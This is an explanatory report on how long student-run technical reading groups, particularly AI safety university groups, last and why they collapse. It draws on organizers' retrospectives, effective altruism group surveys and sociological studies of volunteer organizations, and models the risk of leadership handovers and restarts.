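# Why student-run technical reading groups last or collapse, and what that means for alignment research outside the main hubs

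## What is a student-run technical reading group, and when has one collapsed?

A student-run technical reading group is a group of students who meet regularly, usually weekly during term, to discuss research papers or work through a set curriculum. Members earn no credit and take no exams. The organizer, who recruits members and schedules and runs the meetings, is usually an unpaid student who will graduate within a few years. How long these groups last matters most in subjects that universities do not yet teach, because the group may be the only place on campus where a student can learn the subject.

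AI alignment is research into making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and into finding out when they do not. Campus groups mostly use the wider label "AI safety", which also covers misuse and government policy. At many universities no professor works on any of this, so students have taught one another. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya reports a 2023 survey in which 82 of 329 people, a quarter, named a university group among the four main influences on their careers, more than named any other influence. But the respondents already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and the grantmaker that ran the survey, now called Coefficient Giving, funds such groups. The figure is evidence about how people who entered the field got there, but it does not show how many group members never entered it.

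### An ordinary group and its year

A group usually begins with one or two students at a university that has none. *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, a July 2026 appeal for new founders from the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, describes why few students start one. They must already know about AI safety, know that outside support exists, and be willing to speak publicly about the subject on their own. The initiative found groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities.

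*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, describes in unusual detail how one group was founded. In May 2024, before their final undergraduate year at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, they went to a three-day workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, met people who ran groups elsewhere, and decided they could do the same. They built a team of four by asking around at events and in online channels, and their launch event drew more than fifty people. The main programme was a weekly two-hour meeting with dinner and no homework. Six to eight students read silently for about an hour, then discussed the reading for another hour. A separate drop-in policy reading group averaged about five people. Choosing its readings and planning its sessions took two to four hours a week.

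Errands take up much of an organizer's remaining time. *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, by a former Oxford organizer, lists posters, rooms, attendance lists, emails and letters to the university, jobs that nobody wanted and that often fell to the organizer by default. The organizer had taken over the group while already busy and stressed, because it seemed that no one else would. University systems can also allow only one person to do some of these errands. *Proposed change to Club and Society Regulations*, from Students' Union UCL, describes committee members who stopped answering messages, some of whom were the only person who could book a room or request a payment.

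The academic calendar affects both participation and leadership in student-run groups. UBC's group ran from September to December and from January to April. Its introductory course attracted 58 applications in the first term and 26 in the second, a drop that other groups also see. A small hackathon in the week before final exams drew two people. The founders graduated one academic year after starting the group and passed it to successors. *Academic League of Artificial Intelligence* (Panisson, Vianna and colleagues, 2026) describes a student league at the Federal University of Santa Catarina in Brazil whose rules account for this turnover. Members elect a new board every year, and only students who expect to stay enrolled for at least another year may stand.

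### Three formats

The simplest format is open paper discussion, where anyone may come and the group picks its reading as it goes. The *AISafety.com Reading Group* meets online and is not a student group, but its routine would suit a campus. After small talk and introductions, the host summarizes the paper for about twenty minutes, everyone discusses it, and the group chooses a paper for the following week. This format is easy to start. The Northwestern University AI Safety Club planned to begin with just a weekly paper discussion and grow from there. The drawback is that the readings may not build on each other. The log of UVic AI's *AI Ethics Reading Group*, at the University of Victoria in Canada, ranges from the mathematics of language models through AI policy to machine consciousness, so what newcomers encountered depended a lot on which week they came.

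A facilitated introductory course has a reading list set in advance. Students apply, organizers sort them into small cohorts, and each cohort meets weekly with a facilitator who knows the material. Campus groups often call this a "fellowship". *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv, reports that sixteen cohorts of six to eight students took such a course at Georgia Tech in Atlanta in 2024–25, meeting for ninety minutes a week over six weeks. Because a course has a last session, unlike an open discussion, one can measure what share of the people who started it were there at the end.

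Some groups also run research projects. *Establishing Oxford's AI safety student group*, which its authors no longer fully endorse, describes supervised projects alongside talks and course cohorts, and the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment together paired twenty students with research mentors. The main constraint is finding mentors. Yixiong and Parv write that Georgia Tech's group long struggled to offer research to ordinary members because no professor was actively interested in the topic. In the Brazilian league, students set up a project first and then form a study group to read the literature it needs.

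One organization can run all of this at once. *Get Involved*, a campus group's programme for autumn 2025, lists open meetings every other week, a seminar-style course that requires an application, and a project team. Any of these could stop while the others continued, so a claim that "the group" survived should specify which activity survived.

### Persistence, dormancy and collapse

A group has persisted if it is still meeting regularly at a stated later date. Holidays complicate this test. UVic AI logged 42 sessions between 23 May 2023 and 3 June 2024, with breaks of about five weeks in late summer, eight weeks around New Year and seven weeks in spring, but meetings resumed after each one. At City Students' Union, *Bye Law 7 Student Groups* (2022) allows an officer to disaffiliate a group after four months of inactivity. A group on UBC's calendar, with nothing between April and September,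 could be inactive for about that long every summer. A safer test is whether meetings resume in the next teaching term.

A group that has stopped meeting may be dormant, meaning that somebody could restart it. UVic AI's reading group is an example. The club states on its website that the group no longer runs but could return with enough interest, and it asks anyone who wants the group back to email. The club doesn't explain why the group stopped, so calling it a collapse would be a guess. Under the University of Cape Town's *Society Policy*, a committee declares a society dormant when the society has no elected leadership, consistently fails in its duties or no longer meets the conditions for recognition. Students can ask to revive it once they have a provisional executive, at least fifty members, a plan for keeping the society going and a constitution that the members accept.

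A planned closure is a decision rather than a collapse. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative retrospective 2025 2026* explains why the group ended its "rapid upskilling cohorts", in which students worked through a demanding technical curriculum with mentoring on request. Of roughly forty participants, two still worked with the group. The organizers concluded that nobody could run such a hard curriculum with so little contact, and switched to self-contained workshops of two or three hours.

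Collapse is an unplanned end to meetings with nobody working to restart them. The organizer would typically graduate in May, everyone would assume that somebody else would book the room in September, and no one would. A group is dormant rather than collapsed if someone remains who would help a new organizer. A dormant group can collapse without any visible event when the last person who remembers how things worked leaves the university. A 2015 proposal at Anglia Ruskin Students' Union, *Close Inactive Clubs and Societies Accounts*, counted 72 inactive club accounts across three sites, 43% of them inactive for three years or more. The proposal held that closed clubs should have the chance to reopen, but an English bachelor's degree usually takes three years, so most undergraduates who had known the clubs in that 43% when they were active had probably left.

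A group can also survive in name only, meeting regularly while nobody learns or produces anything. Outsiders find this hard to tell apart from persistence, and official checks are not designed to find it. To count as active under the rules of HISA, the students' association at the University of the Highlands and Islands in Scotland, a group must, among other things, have its officers complete mandatory training and hold elections for interim officers. A group could do both without reading any papers. Eight students who read closely every week, however, would fall far short of Cape Town's fifty members, and the UBC founders chose not to register as an official club. A count based on university registers would therefore include some reading groups that had stopped in all but name and miss some that were thriving.

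### Survival rates and survivorship bias

A survival rate is the share of groups still active after a stated time or event. Suppose twenty groups start in the same September and five are still meeting three years later. The three-year survival rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Now suppose a researcher lists the groups only after the first year, when eight have already ended. Five of the twelve groups on that list survive, so the rate appears to be 42%.

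Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons only from the groups that lasted long enough to be counted. It distorts explanations of why groups last as well as estimates of how many do. Suppose sixteen of the twenty groups served free dinner and four of those survived, while one of the four groups without dinner survived. Dinner made no difference, since a quarter of the groups lasted either way. But a researcher who interviews only the five survivors will find that four served dinner, and may well recommend it in the mistaken belief that it helps groups last.

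The same mistake is easy to make within a single group. In Yixiong and Parv's group, fewer than 20% of the people who took the introductory course became engaged members. They estimate that more than 90% of their organizers and engaged members had taken it, which makes the course look more reliable at producing members than it is.

At UBC, Lucy and Josh asked participants in their course to rate, from one to five, their intention to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 among 22 people at the first session and 3.69 among 16 people at the seventh. Josh thought the course had a modest effect at best, and it may have had none. If the 16 were all among the original 22 and none changed their answers, the whole rise would come from losing six people whose ratings averaged about 2.7.

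Published accounts of student groups call for the same caution, because groups that last are more likely to produce them. The groups at UBC, Oxford and Georgia Tech have retrospectives because they lasted long enough for someone to write one. An organizer whose group fell apart in its fifth week has less to report and less reason to write about it.

### Finishing a course, keeping a group going, producing research

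People who call a reading group successful may mean that its members finished a course, that the group still meets, or that it has become a community producing research. Georgia Tech's technical cohorts did poorly on course completion in 2025–26, ending at about half their starting size, compared with 85% for its policy cohorts. Yet the group, founded in 2022, was still growing, and Georgia Tech reported in April 2026 that members had published 13 papers at leading conferences over two years.

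The result at UBC was closer to the opposite. Attendance at the introductory course held up well compared with other groups, and the founders found people to take over. But when they offered an optional project during the mid-term break, a few participants expressed interest and nobody did one. About seven former participants now work in AI safety, though Lucy and Josh don't claim that the group caused all of those careers.

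The measures diverge because they count different things and depend on different people. Completion measures the share of students who stay for a few weeks. A group can lose half of every cohort and carry on for years, provided it recruits again each September and one or two people are willing to run it. It can also keep nearly everyone to the last session and still have no organizer for the next term. At UBC, for example, only one participant in the first round wanted to facilitate in the second. Research needs mentors and long stretches of free time, and a group can have good attendance and an established weekly meeting without having either. Georgia Tech's organizers put course graduates into teams and mentored them themselves. They expected two of the six projects to yield something publishable, and both were far behind schedule. The main problem was that participants and organizers lacked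 time.

The thirteen papers are not solely the group's own work. One student quoted by Georgia Tech met a faculty member through the group and joined their research on protein structure, and a doctoral student who recruits undergraduates there likens the group to "a third lab". Some of the papers might have appeared without the group, and we cannot tell which ones from a publication count.

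## How often do these groups end, and at what age?

Nobody appears to have published a survival rate for student AI safety groups. The closest substitutes are counts of local groups in a related movement, and studies by sociologists who listed campaigning groups and checked years later which were still active. These suggest that very roughly 5% to 11% of established groups run by volunteers or on small budgets end each year. New student groups may well end more often, but we can't estimate how much more often from these sources, because they leave out most groups that ended young.

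### What a survey of living groups can show

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Its local groups are similar in size to a campus reading group. *Local EA group organizers survey 2019* (Moss) covers 176 of them in more than 40 countries, including 66 student groups. The median group had ten regular attendees, and discussion groups were among the most common events. The median group was three years old, and 43% had started in the previous two years.

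A movement's groups can be young either because the movement is new or because older groups have ended, so the ages of living groups don't by themselves show that most groups end early. A movement that began six years ago, has started 30 groups a year and has never lost one would have 180 groups, with a median age of three years. A movement that has started 30 groups a year for decades and loses a fifth of its groups every year would have roughly 150 groups, with a median age of about three years. A survey of living groups would give almost the same results for both movements, even though the second loses about 30 groups a year.

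To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how many groups had ended. Moss points out that the survey counted only active groups and didn't measure actual attrition. Organizers estimated their groups' chances of continuing without them, but those were forecasts. The groups were young at least partly because of growth. Foundings surged in 2015 and then settled at about 30 a year, judging by the groups still active in 2019.

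Repeating a survey can reveal some losses. If fewer groups give 2016 as their founding year in a later survey than in an earlier one, some of the groups from 2016 have probably ended. Organizers of 222 groups answered the next survey, in 2020, and the researchers saw little sign of yearly attrition when they compared results across years. But only 98 groups had answered in 2017 and 176 in 2019, so each survey was probably reaching older groups that the previous one had missed, which could have hidden the loss of others.

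### A rough estimate from the 2022 census

In December 2022, organizers of 337 effective altruism groups answered a census. Of these groups, 309 were active, 14 were just starting, and 14 had been active but had stopped. The groups that had stopped were about 4% of those that had ever been active, but this figure is almost certainly too low because a collapsed group often has nobody left to answer a census.

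The founding dates in the census allow a better estimate. Of the 281 active groups that gave a date, about 156, or 55%, already existed at the end of 2020. If the same share held for all 362 groups known to be active in January 2023, about 201 of them would have existed at the end of 2020. Since 233 groups were known to be active in late 2020, this suggests that about 32 of them, or 14%, had ended two years later, which is about 7% a year.

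This figure could be wrong in either direction. Groups that skipped the census may have been older or younger than those that answered. Some groups that existed in 2020 may have been discovered only later, which would make losses look smaller than they were. The calculation also combines student groups with city and national ones. Most importantly for new groups, it misses any that started in early 2021 and ended before the census. The 7% is therefore an estimate for groups that had already lasted long enough to be known in 2020.

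The groups in a start-up programme for university groups are closer to a true cohort. The programme took in 76 groups in 2021 and 2022, and 66 of them answered the census. The other ten may have ended or may not have replied, and some of the 66 may have been inactive. Even so, most of these new groups still had someone to reply within two years of joining. They had received outside help, and money for such groups was unusually plentiful at the time. The census came a month after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major funder of effective altruism, so it provides little evidence of how groups fared once funding shrank.

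No census since 2022 seems to have been as detailed. In 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local groups, had 72 university groups in its programme for organizers and was interviewing more. The 2022 census counted 150 active university groups, but it included groups whether or not they were in a support programme, so the lower figure for 2026 doesn't mean that half had ended.

### AI safety groups

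For AI safety groups, there is not even a series of surveys to compare. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative counted groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities, but its count does not show whether each of the other 63 never had a group or had one that ended.

The survival rate depends almost entirely on how many of the 63 universities without a group never had one and how many lost theirs. If 60 never had a group and three lost theirs, then 40 universities have had a group and 7.5% no longer do. If 26 never had one and 37 lost theirs, the share is half. In both cases, 37 of the 100 universities would have a group today. The initiative also lists 36 universities where it most wants to find founders, including Duke, New York University and Swarthmore, but the list does not show whether any of them had a group before.

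A count of universities can miss failures even where a group exists now. If students start a group in 2022, it collapses in 2023, and different students start another in 2025, a 2026 count will show that the university has a group but not that an earlier one collapsed. A true survival rate would have to include such short-lived groups, even those that never built a website or joined a support programme.

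The initiative attributes the gaps mostly to a shortage of founders. That may be right, but the count of 37 would be the same if many founders had started groups that did not last. The remedies would differ, since finding new founders does little for a university where groups keep collapsing.

### Are new groups more likely to end?

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organizations fail more often than old ones, a pattern sociologists call the liability of newness. Kim (2012), in *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*, summarizes the explanations from Stinchcombe and later researchers, including Freeman, Carroll and Hannan. Outsiders do not yet trust a new organization, it has few connections, and its members are still learning their roles and how to work together. Hannan and Freeman added that organizations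 become more rigid as they age, which can help them survive because rigid organizations are more reliable and predictable.

This might apply to a reading group. In its first term, the organizer may not know how to book a room, few students have heard of the group, and no professor can vouch for it. By the third year, someone has probably solved most of these problems, provided that earlier organizers passed on what they learned.

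The liability of newness is the claim that the hazard falls with age. The hazard is the share of groups reaching a given age that end within the next year. Counting the endings at each age is not enough to test the claim, because fewer groups survive to older ages. If 100 groups start together and a fifth of the survivors end every year, 20 end in the first year, 16 in the second and about 13 in the third, even though a new group faces the same risk as an old one.

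Even a falling hazard does not prove that any group becomes safer with age. Suppose half the groups are weak and have a 50% chance of ending each year, while the other half are strong and have a 10% chance. In the first year, 30% of all groups end. Most of the survivors are strong, so the overall hazard drops to 24% in the second year and 19% in the third, although no group's own chances have changed. Helping a new group through a difficult first year could benefit it for a long time if groups become safer through experience, but it may only postpone the end if the hazard falls just because weak groups end early.

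Other researchers have argued that the first months are the safest. Kim describes work by Brüderl and Schüssler and by Fichman and Levinthal, who found reasons to expect a "honeymoon" after founding. A new organization starts with resources and enthusiasm that can sustain it for a while even if things are going badly. The risk of ending rises as these run out, then falls again for the organizations that survive. This pattern seems at least as plausible for student groups as a steady decline in risk. Founders rarely give up in the month after their launch event, and a group may be in most danger in its second or third year, when the founders graduate or lose interest.

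*Paradise Lost*, a study of American communes between 1609 and 1965, found strong support for the idea that communes gained from maturing but also suffered from ageing. It also found that a commune's chances of survival depended on how long its design had existed, since familiar designs gained legitimacy. If the same holds for AI safety groups, a new group might do better today than a similar one would have when few students or universities had heard of them. But the parallel with a weekly discussion is loose, because people lived in these communes and often depended on them for their livelihood.

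### How many volunteer groups ended when researchers followed them

The largest relevant study, *American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994), covers American peace groups at the end of the Cold War. It began with a national directory of about 7,700 groups. For a survey in 1988, Colwell selected every eligible group with a reported annual budget of at least $30,000 and a random 5% of the others. Of the groups selected, 411 responded. Before a second survey in 1992, the researchers tried to contact all 411 again. They confirmed that 57 had closed or stopped working on peace. They presumed that another 33 had closed, since letters to those groups came back and nobody could reach them by phone.

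Those 90 groups make up 22% of the 411, but groups with smaller budgets ended far more often. Of these 139 groups, 51 ended (37%), compared with 39 of the 272 groups with larger budgets (14%). The smaller groups are the better comparison for a reading group. In 1988 their median membership was 63 and their median annual spending was $6,250.

The smaller groups were also younger. Two-thirds had started since 1980, compared with 47% of the larger ones, so part of the gap may reflect age. The presumed closures are uncertain too, because a small group run from a member's home can become unreachable when that member moves. The peace movement was also shrinking in these years. It had grown quickly in the early 1980s, then lost much of its urgency as relations with the Soviet Union improved. Interest in AI safety has been rising, so its groups may close at a lower rate.

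However, the study missed many of the earliest closures. The 411 groups exclude 21 of the 346 smaller groups in the sample because they had closed or become unreachable before the 1988 questionnaires went out. They also exclude some groups that had not replied and that the researchers later learned by telephone no longer existed.

In 2003, researchers interviewed 187 environmental groups in North Carolina from a random sample of 400, drawn from a list of 738. Kim checked which of the 177 groups with sufficiently complete answers were still active in January 2010 and found that 35 (20%) had become inactive. The share was 28% among the 76 groups run entirely by volunteers and 14% among the 101 with paid staff.

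The two studies covered different lengths of time, so the table below converts each result into the constant yearly loss that would produce it.

| Groups | Followed for | Ended | Average loss per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace groups, smaller or unreported budgets | 4 years | 37% | about 11% | Colwell and Bond |
| Peace groups, larger budgets | 4 years | 14% | about 4% | Colwell and Bond |
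| Environmental groups, volunteers only | 7 years | 28% | about 5% | Kim |
| Environmental groups, some paid staff | 7 years | 14% | about 2% | Kim |

If 5% of groups ended each year, about 86 of 100 would remain after three years, compared with about 70 at 11% a year. At either rate, most volunteer groups would last at least three years, but these rates come from groups that were far from new. The environmental groups averaged 23 years old, much older than any campus AI safety group.

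Kim did find the liability of newness among groups run only by volunteers. After adjusting for size, budget and activities, Kim estimated that a group twice as old as another had about a third of the odds of ending. Groups with paid staff showed no such pattern, and the age effect was no longer clear when Kim analysed both types together with similar adjustments. The result for volunteers also rests on only about 21 closures, which Kim tried to explain with eleven factors, so a handful of unusual groups could change the estimates considerably.

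### Which groups lasted

Resources are the most consistent predictor of survival. *Legitimacy, Strategy, and Resources in the Survival of Community-Based Organizations* (Walker and McCarthy, 2010) studied groups that organized people in low- and moderate-income areas between 1990 and 2004. Groups were considerably more likely to survive if they had outside resources or raised even a small amount of money from their own communities. Older groups and urban groups were also more likely to survive. *Strategy matters* (Edwards and McCarthy, 2004) examined local chapters of Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a US campaign, over a short period and found that chapters with a patron at their founding were more likely to last.

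This may not apply directly to a reading group. An earlier version of the community study, *Explaining the Survival of Poor People's Social Movement Organizations* (Walker and McCarthy, 2005), sampled only groups that had won grants. Funders may also choose groups that would have lasted anyway. In Kim's study, larger budgets were associated with survival only among groups with paid staff. For volunteer groups, the number of members seemed to matter more, although the evidence was weak. That fits reading groups, which mostly need a room, some readings and someone willing to run them. A larger membership at least gives the organizer more people to ask for help.

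Connections outside the group also helped. The drunk-driving chapters did better when they had more weak ties (casual acquaintances across the community rather than close friends). Kim found that environmental groups that dealt with local and state government were less likely to end, whether or not they had paid staff. Kim also reports that Edwards and Marullo, in a 1995 article on closures among the peace groups, found a similar benefit from work on state or local legislation.

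A reading group has little reason to lobby a state legislature. The nearest equivalent would be knowing the department administrator, a few professors and the organizers of other student clubs, but this is only an analogy. A simpler explanation for the findings is that energetic groups do more of everything, including meeting officials, and may last because of their energy.

The anti-drunk-driving chapters that grew out of existing groups were less likely to persist, and so were those whose leaders already knew one another through civic activities. Kim had expected environmental groups with a parent organization to do better but found no clear effect. An established computing club may still be a convenient place to start a reading group, because it already has members, a mailing list and room bookings, but these studies give no reason to think the group will last longer there.

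Formal affiliation with a larger body also had mixed results. Walker and McCarthy found that community groups in national or regional networks survived more often, but mostly because the networks brought resources. Among Kim's staffed groups, those that belonged to a larger organization had nearly twelve times the odds of ending as those that didn't. That number is too imprecise to take literally, since only about 14 staffed groups ended, but it is a reason not to assume that affiliation alone protects a group.

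Paid staff and formal procedures make less difference than the raw closure rates suggest. In Kim's study, volunteer groups ended twice as often as staffed ones, but the gap largely disappeared after adjusting for other differences, such as membership and activities. Kim reports that Edwards and Marullo found that small local peace groups with a moderate degree of professional staffing were more likely to end than those run entirely by volunteers. They also found that groups with a basic formal structure were less likely to end, but in Kim's volunteer groups, formal structure had no clear effect after adjusting for other factors.

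### How far the findings apply to students

Almost none of this evidence comes from student groups. Kim's sample excluded high school and college groups, and only ten of the 411 peace groups described young people or students as their main constituency. The closure rates are less likely to apply to student groups than the findings on members and outside contacts, which probably carry over in some form because any volunteer group needs people and goodwill.

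Student organizers in Moss's survey were more confident than city organizers that their groups would continue. A student organizer can't stay for twenty years as the leader of an adult group can, which is a reason to expect student groups to end more often. But universities also supply thousands of new students every autumn, whereas a small town may have only a few people interested in peace or the environment.

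Age in years may also be a poor measure of a student group's risk. A founder in the final year of a degree has to hand the group over after about a year, while one who starts it in the first year may stay until it is three or four years old. Two groups could therefore be equally healthy on their first anniversary even though one is about to lose its organizer, and a survival study that recorded only founding dates would not distinguish them.

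## What happens when the organizers graduate?

Every student organizer leaves within a few years, so a reading group lasts only if it keeps finding new ones. Most other volunteer groups can put off replacing their leaders. *The free-fall of volunteer leaders in Australian grassroots associations* (Mex, 2022) reports a survey of clubs and societies in South Australia. Two-thirds of respondents from groups without paid staff said their group had trouble recruiting leaders, but 78% also said that mostly the same people served on the committee year after year. A bowls club can keep its treasurer for a decade if it can't find a new one, whereas a student reading group has to find a new organizer before the current one graduates.

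Most organizers who have written about handovers say the hardest part is finding a willing successor. Training, paperwork and the first term under new leadership cause further losses, though these are easier to prevent. No study appears to have tested whether planning a handover makes a group more likely to survive, so the advice below rests on organizers' experience.

### Finding a successor

In Rethink Priorities' *EA groups survey 2020*, the median organizer estimated that running an effective altruism group took its organizers about 20 hours a month in total. That workload is less of an obstacle than finding someone who wants the job, knows the subject and will still be enrolled next year.

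Antonio, in *What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession*, advises organizers to start planning a year to a year and a half before they leave. The advice comes from two months of interviews and conversations with organizers and their mentors. Some organizers had assumed that a keen member would naturally take over, while others had settled on a successor without finding out how much that person wanted the job. Students also need time to learn enough to lead a group, and by then they may have only a year left before they graduate.

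The founders at the University of British Columbia (UBC) could not have followed this timetable, because they started their group in their final year. Lucy and Josh knew from the outset that they would need successors and still found the search hard. It helped that their launch event went well. Three people volunteered that day, and two of them had joined the core team by the end of the year. The leadership team grew from four people to twelve, and the founders found successors they considered capable. They advise others to ask their most engaged members directly, in individual conversations, whether they are interested.

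Even a large team can lack a leader. *10 mistakes I made during our uni group succession* describes a student vegan club with about ten motivated volunteers. The founder expected one of them to take over, or the group to run the club together using good planning systems. None of them was suited to leading it, and the founder concluded that people in a team without a leader tend to wait for someone else to act first. The founder then spent a long time encouraging one responsible but anxious volunteer without telling her she was the intended successor, and she eventually left the club. The person who took over was a friend of a friend who had never been involved with the club.

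The former Oxford organizer traced the same problem to recruitment. Oxford's AI safety group had aimed to attract technical students who wanted to do research. When it needed a new leader, most members found research more interesting and prestigious than organizing, and few were well organized. The organizer thought the next handover went very well but attributed this to luck. Any technical reading group may have this problem, since people who enjoy discussing difficult papers every week won't necessarily enjoy organizing tasks such as booking rooms.

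At some universities, an organizer can prepare a successor but can't appoint one. Queen's University Belfast Students' Union's *Committee Handover* requires every active club to elect its committee by secret ballot and let any student member stand. This may be a good thing. *Succession Planning*, a set of teaching notes on running projects, advises leaders against choosing a successor alone, because they are not objective and the project may now need someone with different strengths.

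### Training

The main organizer of Yale's effective altruism group traditionally steps back in their final year of study and becomes an adviser. According to *Student groups should prioritize succession planning*, this has helped the group do more. The new organizer takes charge while the old one is still on campus to answer questions. The account also recommends that possible successors work alongside the organizer before the change, and that the old and new organizers keep meeting afterwards.

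Yale's approach fits a four-year degree better than a three-year one. At Yale a student can spend two years learning, one leading and one advising, but a three-year degree would leave only the first year for learning. In a weaker version, which Antonio also suggests, the organizer becomes an adviser by their last term, so the successor can practise during a quieter part of the year, before the autumn recruitment drive.

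Organizers can train a successor gradually by giving them real tasks, such as running the weekly meeting or the next introductory course, and working on them together. Antonio warns that organizers often neglect this shared work because they concentrate on logistics or spend too long designing committee roles. UBC's group partly rehearsed its handover without planning to, when Lucy spent the second term on a research fellowship in London. Other members of the leadership team took on more responsibility, with one person leading each programme. By the time both founders graduated, the group had operated for months with one of them away.

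Written instructions help with recurring tasks. Yale's group keeps templates for events such as retreats, and Lucy and Josh recommend that everyone on the team document their role before the year ends. But a new organizer can't learn from a document how to bring a quiet member into a discussion, or which professor ignores emails but will talk for an hour in person.

### Accounts, rooms, money and contacts

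The formal transfer often falls in the summer, when students are away. At University College London, the old committee's term ended on 12 June 2026 and the new committee's began the next day. Students' Union UCL's *Committee handover and re-registration* requires a new president to complete training and have staff approve the group's registration documents before getting access to the room booking system. The group's email account and the code it needs to make payments depend on the same process. Staff must also approve a risk assessment before the group runs any activity. A president who starts this in late September could easily have no room for the first meeting.

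A student group can lose money when its committee changes. At Queen's University Belfast, only the outgoing committee can use a club's account until 31 July, and the students' union reimburses members only in the committee year in which they made a purchase. If a student buys food for a reading group in May and the committee forgets to process the claim, the next committee can't repay it. The union also warns that clubs that delay their elections until autumn may miss the chance to apply for a grant. At the University of Toronto Mississauga, new leaders need a letter to put the group's bank account in their names, and must renew the group's recognition over the summer.

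Lost passwords are a smaller problem, but they can permanently lock a club out of its accounts. The union at Queen's can arrange a reset for a club's official inbox, but not for its social media. If nobody can get into an account, the union advises the new committee to report the page for removal and start another. Clubs can largely prevent this by setting up every account with the club's email address rather than an organizer's personal one.

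Contacts are the least visible loss. Amnesty UK's *Student Groups*, a guide for its campus branches, describes new committee members who don't know how their students' union works, where the group keeps its supplies or whom to contact at Amnesty. If only one organizer knows all this, the group has a truck factor of one, meaning one departure could put it in serious trouble. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* lists a truck factor of one as a warning sign, along with interested students who can't find out for themselves how to apply for a leadership role.

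Informal groups avoid most of the paperwork but depend more on contacts. UBC's unregistered group struggled all year to find rooms. Lucy and Josh suggest making friends with graduate students, professors, managers of student residences or anyone else who can book space. Those arrangements are personal, so the outgoing organizer needs to introduce the successor to each contact before leaving.

### The first term without the old leader

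Antonio reports that groups often get worse for a while after a handover, as new organizers learn the job and change the plans. This is particularly harmful in autumn. UBC's introductory course received more than twice as many applications in the first term as in the second, so an organizer who is still learning in September may miss the best chance of the year to recruit members, including the next organizer.

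A former leader who stays too involved can also cause trouble. At the vegan club, the founder kept calling meetings, drafting plans and assigning tasks after a successor had started. Members still treated the founder as the leader and waited for the founder to fix problems. Other people began offering ideas only once the founder stopped talking in meetings. The club survived, and the founder later handed over a second group much more smoothly.

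A successor can also inherit too much of the old leader's plan. The Oxford organizer largely repeated the previous year's programme, partly because it was easier than designing a new one and partly because they believed smarter people had already worked it out. Looking back, they thought a programme of their own would have been more motivating. A handover that passes on every procedure might still fail if the new organizer feels they are only maintaining someone else's programme.

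### How the risk adds up

The figures here and in the discussion of restarts are illustrations, not estimates. If each yearly handover succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier years, a group's chance of surviving n handovers is p^n. The chance of surviving five is 12% if p is 0.65 and 59% if p is 0.9. Even a group whose handovers usually succeed will probably end within a few years unless its success rate is very high.

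The value of p depends on how many people might take over. If there are k candidates and each would independently accept with probability q, the chance that at least one accepts is:

p = 1 − (1 − q)^k

The table assumes that each candidate has a 40% chance of accepting and that one acceptance is all a handover needs.

| Candidates each year | Chance that a handover succeeds | Chance of surviving five handovers |
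|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1% |
| 2 | 64% | 11% |
| 3 | 78% | 30% |
| 4 | 87% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 67% |

Making the job more attractive can help as much as finding more candidates. With two candidates, raising each one's chance of accepting from 40% to 60% brings the chance that at least one accepts to 84%, compared with 78% if a third candidate is added at 40%. An organizer could drop the least useful activities or, where money is available, get the role paid.

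The formula stops working when candidates' decisions depend on the same events. In the extreme case, the whole leadership team comes from one graduating class. Three co-organizers who graduate with the leader can't take over, so they add nothing to k. Such a team can look secure for two years, because any member could replace any other, and then lose everyone in the same week. In Moss's 2019 survey, this was a major worry even for larger groups.

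Choosing all the candidates from the year below is better, but they may still all be busy at once. Suppose that each of three candidates has a 70% chance of accepting in half of all years, and a 10% chance in the other half, when a demanding project or internship season affects them all. Each candidate still has a 40% chance on average, but the chance that at least one accepts is 62%, compared with 78% if their decisions were independent. A group is therefore more likely to find a successor among candidates from different years and courses than among the same number of close classmates.

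Choosing younger organizers reduces the number of handovers because they have longer before they graduate. If each handover has a 65% chance of succeeding, a group that changes organizers every year has an 8% chance of surviving six years. If each organizer stays for two years, the group needs only three handovers and its chance rises to 27%. But a second-year student has had less time to learn the subject.

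Applying one average p to every group underestimates how many survive several handovers when p varies between groups. If p is 0.9 for half the groups and 0.4 for the other half, about 30% survive five handovers. If every group had the average p of 0.65, about 12% would.

### Restarting a dormant group

A failed handover need not end a group forever, because another student may restart it. Let d be the share of active groups that stop each year and r the share of dormant groups that restart. If a is the share of groups active at a given time, then d × a stop each year and r × (1 − a) restart. In the long run the two balance, which gives:

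a = r/(r + d)

If 35% of active groups stop each year and 10% of dormant ones restart, about 22% will be active in the long run. If all the groups were active at the start, 26% would be active after five years, compared with 12% if none restarted.

The long-run share depends only on the ratio of r to d, so either halving the rate at which groups stop or doubling the rate at which they restart would raise it from 22% to 36%. If the stopping rate were halved, a group would typically run for nearly six years and then stay dormant for ten. If the restart rate were doubled instead, it would run for about three years and stay dormant for five. Members who need several years together to develop expertise would be better off with the longer run.

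*The Short Timelines Strategy* claims that finding a successor is much easier than resurrecting a group later, though it gives no figures. This seems likely, since a successor inherits members, a room and someone to ask for advice, while a person restarting a group may inherit only its name. The formula also assumes that a group is as likely to restart after six years of dormancy as after six months, but the chance probably falls as former members graduate.

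Keeping records somewhere they will remain after the students leave could slow that decline. Students' Union UCL asks departing committees to write a handover document and send it to the union, even when nobody has been elected to replace them. The next student who wants to run the group can then start from that document. The University of Cape Town makes restarting harder by requiring a dormant society to have at least fifty members before it can return.

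### What organizers predicted

In 2019, Moss asked organizers of effective altruism groups how likely their group was to continue after the current organizers left. Of those who answered, 58% thought their group was more likely than not to survive. About 15% put the chance above 90%, and about 12% thought their group was almost certain to end. The most common reason for expecting a group to end was the lack of a motivated or suitable replacement, followed by the group being too small.

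The median forecast was 61–70% for university groups and 41–50% for city groups. One would expect the reverse because students have to leave, and Moss suggests that student organizers may simply have been more optimistic.

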